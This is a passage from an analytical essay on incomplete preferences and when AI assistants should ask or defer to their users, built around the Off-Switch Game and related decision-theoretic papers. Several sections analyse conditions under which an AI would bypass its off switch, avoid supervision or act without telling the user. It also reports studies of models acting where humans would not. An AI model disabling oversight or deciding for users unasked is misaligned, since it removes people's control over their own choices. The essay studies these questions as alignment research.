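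Even when only judging, the models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the three human annotators would not have. Nearly half of the annotators' majority verdicts were two to one. The study is also about permission, which is different from incomparability because an agent may need permission to do the one thing that its user clearly prefers.

In Pochampally's study, the experimenters also answered every question an agent asked with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then took the action after 97.5% of simple requests for permission, but after only 65% of questions that offered an alternative. This is unsurprising, since "yes" doesn't answer a question like "law or the clarinet?" An agent with a gap in its preferences needs its user to pick an option, which an approval button doesn't let them do.

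At least one agent does ask such questions in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 completed turns of its coding agent, Claude Code. When the agent stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to seek approval 11% of the time. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. The figures also come from programmers, who are usually available to answer.

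Models vary a good deal in how readily they hand over decisions. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studied prediction tasks that a model could complete or pass to a human, and found that the thresholds at which GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini handed over differed by 38 percentage points. Telling models how bad an error or a handover would be, and letting them reason at length, brought their decisions close to optimal. This works when the agent lacks knowledge, but it doesn't help an agent decide whether to ask a user who is torn, because there is no error for the agent to weigh.

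### Whom to ask, and how

Now suppose the assistant has two users instead of one, a couple who must move to one of two towns, and represents each partner with a utility function. It can't rank the towns, although each partner can. If it asks only one of them, it hands that partner the decision. It has to find out who may decide, and neither utility function contains that information. Chang's hiring committee meets, debates and commits on behalf of the firm, but a couple may have no such procedure. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of agents that plan trips for groups, uses a modest procedure. The agent can ask a traveller to give something up, such as a visit to Xi'an's city wall, and changes its record of their wishes only if they agree. If they refuse or don't reply, the record stays the same.

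The way an assistant describes the options can also steer the answer. Someone with a clear preference has a reason to resist a slanted description, but someone who is torn can go either way without acting against any preference. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as term or whole life insurance. With neutral notes about the user in memory, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 0–3% of answers. When the notes added that the user prefers short, simple answers, the share rose to 3–38%, depending on the model. When asked whether to take two young children to Edinburgh by train or by air, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite told the user to take the train and gave no reason for flying.

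The user had asked for brevity, not for someone else to decide. Cahyono got better results by having the model first list what the user must know, then look at their profile and write the short answer. When an anxious user had asked for simplicity, this reduced how often DeepSeek V4 Pro decided for them from 60% to 15%, and how often Claude Haiku 5.5 did from 40% to zero, though with only 20 answers per model. An assistant that asks about the two jobs should likewise give the main point in favour of each and let the person answer "either".

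### When nobody replies

Waiting for an answer is also a choice. Suppose the law offer (A) lapses on Friday, while the clarinet job and a law job that pays €1,000 less (A−) stay open until Monday. If the assistant asks on Friday and waits over the weekend, it gives up A. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, then doesn't allow it to pick A− by itself, so if the person stays silent, it has to take the clarinet job. If they reply on Sunday that they want law, they get the job that pays €1,000 less. The assistant should therefore ask early and tell the person what it will do if it doesn't hear from them.

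Better still, the person can leave an instruction beforehand, such as to take the law job if nobody can reach them. The decision is then still theirs, even if they are unavailable. Models seem able to follow such instructions. When Pochampally gave three models written rules about when to act and when to ask, their accuracy was at least 97%, though the cases were simple. Chang requires a commitment to be real, which would still rule out a default setting that the user never looked at.

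Without instructions, the assistant may take either job, and picking at random is quick, easy and arguably fair. But it can often do better by considering which choice the person could still undo. If the clarinet job has a one-month trial period and the law firm wants a two-year contract, the assistant should accept the clarinet job so that the person can decide when they get back.

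## When an AI that serves a human has reason to defer

Designers can tell an assistant to leave hard choices to its user. More ambitiously, they could build one that tries only to satisfy its user's preferences, so that it has reason to ask even if nobody has told it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this happens in a small assistance game, where a human and a machine both try to maximize the human's utility function but only the human knows what it is.

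Suppose the person works in law and an orchestra offers them a job. The assistant has three options:

- **Act:** accept the offer without asking.
- **Do nothing:** let the offer lapse, so that the person stays in law.
- **Defer:** tell the person about the offer and let them approve or block it.

In the original game, the person blocks an action by pressing the machine's off switch, and the machine must bypass the switch to act without asking. A reason to defer is therefore also a reason to leave the switch alone.

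### What an answer is worth

Assume for now that the person has a single utility function, so they rank the two jobs. Staying in law counts as 0, and one unit is worth €1,000 a year to them. Given the assistant's evidence, the value of the orchestra job is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Accepting the offer then has an expected value of 1, and doing nothing has a value of 0.

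If the person never makes mistakes, deferring is worth 1.40. There is a 31% chance that the orchestra job is worse than law, and in those cases it is worse by 1.28 on average, so blocking the offer then saves 0.31 × 1.28, or about 0.40. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse for the machine in expectation than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is better or worse than doing nothing.

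The gain exists only because the person's answer depends on what the job is worth to them. If lightning blocked 31% of offers regardless of their value, leaving the offer open to it would be worth only 0.69.

People do make mistakes, of course. In February 2025, Benavoli and colleagues recast the game so that the person first sends the machine a record of their past choices, from which it learns their utility function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, extended this work in December. In their model, the person adds a random error to their valuation of each option. With the status quo at 0, their formula for the value of deferring reduces to

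V = μ Φ(μ/t) + (s²/t) φ(μ/t), where t = √(s² + 2σ²).

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the offer's value, σ is the standard deviation of each error, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. With μ = 1 and s = 2, the formula gives these results:

| Error on each valuation (σ) | Chance that the person blocks the offer | Value of deferring | Best option |
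|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 1.40 | defer |
| 1 | 34% | 1.26 | defer |
| 5 | 45% | 0.77 | act |

The assistant should stop asking when σ exceeds about 2.35. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the machine's best option depends on only five statistics. But it models an irrational person as someone who minimises their own utility, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unrealistic.

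### Why the machine has to be unsure

Suppose the assistant is certain that the orchestra job is worth exactly 1. An error-free person would approve it, so deferring would also be worth 1. If the person makes errors with σ = 1, they wrongly block the offer 24% of the time, and deferring is worth only 0.76. So an assistant that is certain of the person's utility never gains by deferring, and it loses by deferring if the person makes errors.

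Designers can't solve this by making the assistant overestimate its uncertainty. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 but the assistant believes it is 2, it will ask a person whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. It expects to get 1.26 but gets 0.80 on average, which is less than it would have got by accepting the offer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this loss grows when the assistant has more actions to choose from.

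Benavoli and colleagues tested how well a machine needs to represent its uncertainty. In each of 1,000 simulated cases, they drew a utility function at random, gave the machine 30 noisy answers based on it, and let the machine choose among the three options. They compared four methods of learning from the answers. A machine that kept only its single best guess, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred, which the theory already implied. The more useful finding is that the other three methods, which represent uncertainty, led to similar decisions, although some need much less computation than others. All the simulated people had a single utility function, so they didn't test incomparable options.

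Uncertainty about what a person wants doesn't always give a machine reason to defer, because the machine might learn about the person in some other way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it might then disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where else a machine can get its information, as well as on how accurate its doubts are. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a machine might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn the person's actual preferences. Benavoli and colleagues accept that their guarantees can fail if the machine and the person have different beliefs about the world.

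### How forced answers make a torn person look careless

When developers train language models on human preferences, they commonly show someone two answers and ask which is better. Benavoli and colleagues object that this person can't say the two are incomparable. They ask what a machine would learn from a rational person who has two utility functions but must always pick one answer as better.

They assume that this person adds the two functions using a weight that varies slightly between occasions. Suppose the weight on u₁ averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Law scores (10, 0) and the clarinet scores (0, 10), so the person picks law whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is half the time. If law pays €1,000 more, the person picks it whenever the weight is above 0.45, or 69% of the time. If it pays €1,000 less, the person picks it 31% of the time. But the person always picks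 the better-paid of two law jobs, because both functions score it higher.

In general, let X lead Y by d₁ on u₁ and by d₂ on u₂, and let the weight on u₁ have mean m and standard deviation τ. Then the probability that the person picks X is approximately

Φ( (m d₁ + (1 − m) d₂) / (τ |d₁ − d₂|) ).

This has the same form as the model of a person who makes errors. The person has made no mistakes, because neither job was better. But to the machine, they seem to have a single utility function, the weighted average, and to make mistakes when applying it, especially where u₁ and u₂ disagree most.

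The machine will therefore give their answers less weight than it should. In the choice between law and the clarinet, the apparent error in the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 20 = 2. An error of that size would cut the value of deferring in the first example from 1.40 to 1.17. The assistant would still ask, since acting without asking is worth 1. Benavoli and colleagues reach the stronger conclusion that the machine will always avoid supervision, but only for a machine with no uncertainty.

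Their argument is more worrying if the machine keeps learning. As it collects forced answers, its uncertainty about the weighted average shrinks, but the apparent error stays the same. In the example, it stops asking once its standard deviation falls below about 1.5 and makes the choice itself, using an exchange rate between the two careers that the person never endorsed.

If people can answer "incomparable", the machine can learn both functions. Benavoli and colleagues demonstrate this with 100 choices among 60 options, in which the simulated person could keep more than one option from a menu. The machine recovered the two functions, but only up to changes of scale that preserve the order of the options. It still has to infer why someone answered "incomparable". Benavoli and colleagues also model a person who has a single utility function but can't tell apart two options with similar values,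 and this person might give the same answer as someone who is torn.

### Deferring to someone with two utility functions

With two utility functions, each of the assistant's options has a pair of expected values. Benavoli and colleagues compare these pairs by maximality or by E-admissibility, and call an option "dominated" if the rule used excludes it. They assume that a person who gets to decide approves the assistant's proposal only if that person prefers it to the status quo, and otherwise keeps the status quo.

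Their Proposition 5 lists four cases:

| | The machine is certain of both functions | The machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The person makes no errors | deferring is never dominated | deferring is never dominated |
| The person makes errors | deferring is always dominated | it depends on the case |

The paper concludes that letting people express incomparability restores the results for a single function. This change does stop the machine from treating a preferential gap as a mistake, but the top right entry in the table is wrong under the paper's own assumption about the status quo.

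Suppose that, compared with law, the orchestra job scores either (10, −1) or (−1, 10), with equal probability. The person knows which, but the assistant doesn't. Either way, the person has no preference between the jobs and stays in law, so deferring has an expected score of (0, 0). If the assistant accepts the offer without asking, the expected score is (4.5, 4.5), which is higher on both functions. Deferring is therefore dominated, even though the person makes no errors and the assistant is uncertain.

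The proof wrongly applies the single-function argument to each function separately. That would be valid if the person could have both the better job according to u₁ and the better job according to u₂, but they can only have one job. (The February paper proved the result only for options that the person can compare. Under maximality, the bottom left entry also needs that restriction, since a gamble between law and the clarinet isn't worse than either.) Deferring to an error-free person is still never worse than doing nothing, because they approve only what they prefer.

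The assumption about the status quo, which is Bewley's rule of inertia, causes the problem. An assistant that defers to someone who follows this rule reproduces its defects. The outcome depends on which job the person started in, and the person can miss gains, as Wentworth's pizza committee does.

To see how much the assumption matters, suppose that the orchestra job's lead over law has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on each function, and that the two leads are independent. Acting is then worth 1 on each function. The value of deferring to an error-free person depends on what they do when they are torn:

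| What the person does when torn | Value of deferring on each function |
|---|---|
| keeps the status quo | 0.97 |
| tosses a coin | 1.04 |
| lets the assistant go ahead | 1.12 |
| weighs the two functions equally | 1.20 |

Letting the assistant go ahead guarantees that deferring is never worse than acting, but deferring can then be worse than doing nothing. Keeping the status quo has the opposite weakness. A person who always applies the same positive weights avoids both problems. They get the better option by those weights every time, so neither acting nor doing nothing can score higher on both functions. However, this guarantee comes from behaving as if their preferences were complete.

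### Permission to ask is not a reason to ask

When the person has one utility function and makes no errors, an uncertain assistant is required to ask, because asking is worth more than any other option. When the person has two, asking is sometimes better on both, as in the last three rows of the table. But in many cases Proposition 5, even if it were correct, could show at most that the assistant is permitted to ask.

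Suppose the assistant knows that law scores (10, 0) on u₁ and u₂, and the clarinet scores (0, 10). Accepting the offer gives (0, 10), and doing nothing gives (10, 0). If the person is equally likely to pick either, deferring gives (5, 5). None of these is better than another, so maximality permits all three, and the assistant may move the person to an orchestra without telling them. In the original game, this would permit the assistant to disable the off switch. E-admissibility even forbids deferring if the set contains only u₁ and u₂, because (5, 5) is best on neither.

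Benavoli and colleagues write that the machine remains undecided in such cases and takes no action. But doing nothing is one of the three options, and it settles the matter in favour of law. Under the model, the machine has no more reason to do nothing than to accept the offer.

Questions also take up people's time. With one utility function, a cost of asking simply reduces the value of deferring. In the first example, the assistant should ask an error-free person if the question costs less than 0.40, and a person whose errors have σ = 1 if it costs less than 0.26. Benavoli and colleagues show that any cost at all stops a machine with no uncertainty from asking, even if the person never errs, since their answer can't tell it anything. They advise people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalise the machine for sending messages. (They set the cost in proportion to the value of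 the status quo. A fixed cost is easier to interpret, because a utility function has no natural zero.)

If the assistant knows that a person is torn, some other option is better than asking on both utility functions, even if asking lowers each only slightly. Suppose asking lowers each by 0.1. If the person would stay in law, asking gives (9.9, −0.1), which is worse than doing nothing. If they would sometimes choose the clarinet, the assistant could toss a coin weighted to match and avoid the loss. The assistant might still have reason to ask if it suspected that the person had a ranking it hadn't discovered. But if they really are torn, a reason to ask has to come from outside their two utility functions, for instance from their right to choose their own career.

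Designers could therefore add a rule that the assistant should defer whenever maximality permits it. That works if asking causes no loss, but maximality rules out questions that do cause a loss before the new rule can apply. The designers would also have to leave the loss from asking out of the comparison, up to some limit. Supposing that the person values making the decision, and adding a bonus for this to both functions, isn't enough. A bonus larger than the loss would make asking better than a coin toss with the same odds. But if the person is equally likely to pick either job, the bonus would have to exceed the loss by at least 5 units before asking was better than accepting the clarinet job.

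Benavoli and colleagues use a stronger device for a related problem, which is getting a machine to obey an instruction to shut down. They first consider giving the machine a bonus for obeying that is larger than anything it could gain from its task. But a machine that can gain 10 from each task can gain 1,000 from a hundred of them, so no finite bonus is always large enough. They therefore rank obedience above the task, so that the machine compares its options by how well they perform the task only if they are equally obedient. (This is the "non-Archimedean" part of their title: no amount of success at the task makes up for disobedience.)

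This ranking helps once the person has given an instruction, but someone who has never heard about the orchestra's offer hasn't given one. If designers also ranked asking above everything else, the assistant would ask about every choice, however trivial. They would have to give asking priority only when the person prefers neither option. To identify those cases, the assistant needs to have learnt from people who were allowed to say that two options are incomparable.

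## What incompleteness costs in decisiveness

An assistant that asks its user about every incomparable pair will ask more often the more criteria the user cares about. Suppose the user judges jobs by several criteria, such as pay, interest and location, and prefers one job to another only if it is better on all of them. Suppose the criteria are also independent, so that knowing a job's pay doesn't help to predict how interesting it is. If X and Y are two random jobs, X is better on any one criterion with probability 1/2, and on all d criteria with probability 2⁻ᵈ. The same is true of Y, so the user can rank the pair with probability 2¹⁻ᵈ, which is 1/2 for two criteria and 1/512 for ten.

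On a long menu each option has many rivals, so maximality can still rule out a lot. Say there are 1,000 jobs and only pay and interest matter. If the jobs are listed from best to worst paid, the kth job is maximal if it is the most interesting of the first k, which has a chance of 1/k. So the expected number of maximal jobs is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. If location matters as well, the kth job is maximal if no better-paid job beats it on both interest and location. The chance of that is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/k, and these chances add up to about 29 over all 1,000 jobs. *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives the general formula, which repeats this step for each further criterion.

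| Independent criteria | Chance of ranking a random pair | Maximal options out of 1,000, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 29 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 157 |
| 8 | 1/128 | 537 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 765 |
| 20 | 1/524,288 | 999 |

The number of criteria affects how many options are maximal far more than the length of the menu does. With two criteria, even a million jobs would leave only about 14 maximal ones. But Jacobovic and Zuk prove that nearly every option on a long menu is maximal once the number of criteria is well above the natural logarithm of the menu's length, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 options. According to *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026), the rule excludes almost nothing when the number of criteria is roughly 2.9 times that logarithm. For 1,000 options, that is 20 criteria, which gives a nearly 40% chance that every option is maximal.

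### Why some menus are easier to rank

Real criteria are rarely independent. If better-paid jobs tend to be more interesting, one of two jobs is more likely to be better on both criteria. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and each pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5. With d criteria, the user can then rank a random pair of jobs with probability 2/(d + 1). For ten criteria, that is 18%, compared with 0.2% if the criteria were independent.

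Trade-offs between criteria tend to increase the number of maximal options. If all the jobs have the same total score, a job that is better on one criterion must be worse on another, so every job is maximal. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) uses such menus as an extreme test for software that searches for maximal options. Job markets probably tend to create these trade-offs, because employers struggle to fill a job that is worse than a rival's in every way.

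People also often have a rough idea of how much each criterion matters. Chang's hiring committee accepted any weight on productivity from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on teamwork. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, that committee fails to rank only about one pair of candidates in eight. A committee that accepted every weight from 0 to 1 would fail to rank half of them.

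### What it costs to leave a choice open

If an agent's preferences really don't rank two options, picking one arbitrarily in a single choice leaves it no worse off by those preferences. Delaying the choice usually has a downside, yet many people accept it. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which people choosing between headsets could pay a small fee to put off the decision until the end of the session. About 35% of them paid. An agent that avoids deciding by keeping whatever it has can also miss sure gains, as Wentworth's pizza committee does.

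Insensitivity to small improvements is harder to notice, because it does no harm in any one choice. Suppose the person takes temporary work and chooses every month between law, (10, 0), and the clarinet, (0, 10). Each month a coin toss decides which job comes with a €1,000 bonus, worth 1 on both utility functions. Even with the bonus, neither job is better on both functions, so the person may ignore it and pick at random. They would get the bonus half the time and average (5.5, 5.5) a month. If they always took the job with the bonus, they would average (6, 6).

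An agent that foresees the whole series and compares plans by their expected scores, as under Dynamic Strong Maximality, will reject random picking here. It may still choose law every month, which averages (10.5, 0.5). An agent that treats each month as a separate choice may pick randomly.

### Rules that permit almost anything

Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) that for some goals maximality may rule out almost nothing. He compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saved a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. Someone who wants only to do the most good, counting everyone equally, would seem bound to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

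But saving lives may also raise or lower the future population, since parents who expect their children to survive often have fewer. A larger population may strain the environment more and also produce more inventions. These effects could slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and with so many possible future lives at stake, even a tiny change in that risk could outweigh the lives the nets save. If the donor's evidence leaves a wide range of probabilities open, the nets will do more good on some of them and the wishes on others, so maximality permits either donation. Mogensen expects the same problem with other charities that help people in extreme poverty.

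The argument works only if a rational donor's beliefs must be spread widely enough. Mogensen admits he has no proof of this and appeals to intuition. But he knows of no rival rule that is better than maximality overall, and concludes that donors shouldn't rely on a ranking that conflicts with it.

Some philosophers take such results as a reason to reject imprecise beliefs. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, accepts the lack of guidance instead. Maximality gives sensible advice about ordinary goals. For example, using the pavement is safer than walking into the road without looking under every plausible probability. Maximality stops giving advice when the goal is to improve the whole future of the world, and DiGiovanni attributes this to the ambition of the goal. On this view, adopting more precise beliefs just to get an answer would be motivated reasoning. A donor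 can choose among the permitted options for other reasons, such as a duty to act against a present atrocity.

That defence is strong as a point about belief, but it helps Mogensen's donor less, because the donor is assumed to care only about the total good and so has no other reasons for choosing.

*a note against the maximality rule* (2026) objects instead that the rule uses only the two ends of a range. Suppose the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe is between 0.45 and 0.65. Maximality permits supporting the pause, opposing it or doing nothing, although most of the range is above one half. The note concludes that the agent might as well have exactly even odds. That goes too far, because any evidence for the pause, however slight, would settle the matter for an agent with exactly even odds but not for one with this range. But the rule does ignore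 how much of the range favours each side. DiGiovanni replies that "how much" has no meaning unless the probabilities in the range have weights, and that the agent has no good basis for choosing any.

### Paying not to know

An agent with imprecise beliefs may even pay to avoid learning something relevant. By contrast, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with exact probabilities never expects to do worse by learning something for free before it chooses. This is because it can then pick the best option for each thing it might learn, instead of one option for all cases.

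Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that free evidence can be harmful when probabilities are imprecise. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives the clearest example. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. You can take a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the marbles are divided, the chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1 and you should take it.

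Now suppose someone offers to tell you which urn the coin selected. Whether it is X or Y, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3, and you would have no preference between taking it and refusing it. Either answer would replace a clear preference with a gap, an effect known as dilation.

How you should respond to the offer depends on your decision rule. Γ-maximin, the worst-case rule, would have you refuse the bet once you knew which urn it was. Looking ahead, you would see that learning the urn leads to 0 and not learning it leads to 1, so the rule would require you to pay up to 1 to avoid learning it.

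Maximality permits you to pay to avoid learning, but never requires it. Suppose all the black marbles are in X. Learning is then worth 1.5 if you go on to bet only when the urn is X, and −0.5 if you bet only when it is Y. Since you can't predict which you will do, learning isn't clearly worse than a sure 1. Bradley and Steele prove the general result by applying Good's theorem to each probability in the set. After learning, you might do whatever that probability recommends, and according to that probability this is at least as good as not learning.

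One proposal is to weaken the demand that rational agents never pay to avoid free information, and to require only that they never have to. This saves imprecise beliefs from contradiction, but it is a modest defence, because an agent may still waste money.

An agent that chooses among whole plans can do better. Learning the urn and betting either way is worth exactly 1 on every probability in the set. Paying 0.5 to stay ignorant and then betting is worth 0.5, so the agent rejects that plan. It must then stick to a plan that it accepted, which means it can't follow a policy of refusing the bet whichever urn comes up. Bradley and Steele don't consider this reply, because they assume that an agent can predict its later choices but can't commit to them. Gustafsson would object that once the agent knows the urn, nothing about the other urn gives it a reason to bet.

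### What it costs to force a decision

An agent that must always rank its options avoids these problems, but its rankings may not mean much. Nielsen and Rigotti tested this by asking 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Each person compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles, twice. They had to rank one gamble above the other in one round, but in the other round they could also answer that they ranked the two exactly the same or didn't know how they ranked them.

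To encourage honest answers in the unforced round, the experimenters told people that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then choose a gamble for them. The algorithm ignored every "don't know", so people had a reason to give that answer when they had no preference.

About 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know which option they preferred, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. When the experimenters gave another group incomplete information, or wrote the payoffs as awkward sums, 76% said so at least once. Uncertain beliefs explain little of this, since 37% still reported a gap in their preferences when they knew the exact odds. People also tended to report gaps between gambles that were further apart than the ones they ranked equally, which is what we would expect if large trade-offs cause gaps.

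Forcing people to choose made them less consistent. Their answers violated transitivity in 4.0% of cases, compared with 1.7% in the unforced round. Counting violations that involve ties raises the unforced figure to 3.3%, so the effect is real but may be small. Gaps in people's preferences explain only part of the effect. A pair that the person had left unranked or tied in the unforced round appeared in 29% of the forced violations, but also in 22% of the consistent answers.

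People also reversed 14% of their strict rankings when they had to choose again. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps that people don't know they have, in which case 98% of them have incomplete preferences. Ordinary mistakes would also produce reversals. The pairs that drew many "don't know" answers also drew many reversals from other people, with a correlation of about 0.8. This supports Nielsen and Rigotti's reading, but people might also make more mistakes on hard comparisons.

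Making people choose between simple gambles therefore loses little, and Nielsen and Rigotti agree that forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well there. It probably loses more when the options are complicated. Forced choices can also mislead anyone who learns from the answers, like the assistant that mistakes a torn user for a careless one.

### Ways of narrowing the choice

An agent that still has several permissible options can narrow them down in various ways, and each gives up something different.

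| Method | Where it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Picking at random | any choice | small improvements, and a reason for the choice |
| Fixing one set of weights | any choice | the gap itself |
| Applying a secondary criterion | choices where the criterion favours an option | sometimes, consistency between choices |
| Gathering information | gaps that come from beliefs | time, and occasionally a preference the agent already had |
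| Asking a human | gaps that someone has the knowledge or the right to settle | the human's attention, and offers that lapse meanwhile |

Picking at random takes the least effort and is hard to fault for choices that matter little. Fixing weights is better if small improvements add up over many choices, but the agent will then treat its arbitrary weights as if they expressed a preference.

An agent can use a secondary criterion to choose for reasons while its preferences remain incomplete. Clifton's *Bracketing cluelessness* (2025) proposes one for donors in Mogensen's position that could justify setting aside highly speculative effects. Such a donor could prefer bed nets for the lives they save now. However, the resulting ranking may contain cycles, and the theory doesn't yet fully cover sequences of choices. Levi's secondary criterion, which favors the option with the best worst case, also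 sacrifices some consistency. DiGiovanni's *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, which followed a month after Clifton's paper, makes a proposal related to Clifton's.

Information helps an agent choose only if it addresses the reason their preferences are incomplete. Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of someone who can't choose between two insurance policies. Facts about their health will help if they don't know how likely they are to fall ill, but not if they don't know how much risk they can tolerate. Even when the gap is in an agent's beliefs, a lot of research may not close it. DiGiovanni imagines someone who has no idea whether a pause in AI development would do more good than harm, and who then learns that a letter supporting it has 40,000 signatures instead of 34,000. The extra signatures are evidence for the pause but don't settle the question, and the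 same may be true of research that addresses only the tractable parts of a problem. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) objects that it is too early to conclude that no amount of investigation could help. The two positions are compatible, since someone can keep investigating while admitting that the next study probably won't settle the question.

Asking takes more effort per question than any method except research, but one answer can settle many later choices. When Chang's committee commits to productivity, it rules out every weight on productivity up to 0.5. The share of candidate pairs it can't rank then falls from about one in eight to one in sixteen, so the system has to ask half as often.
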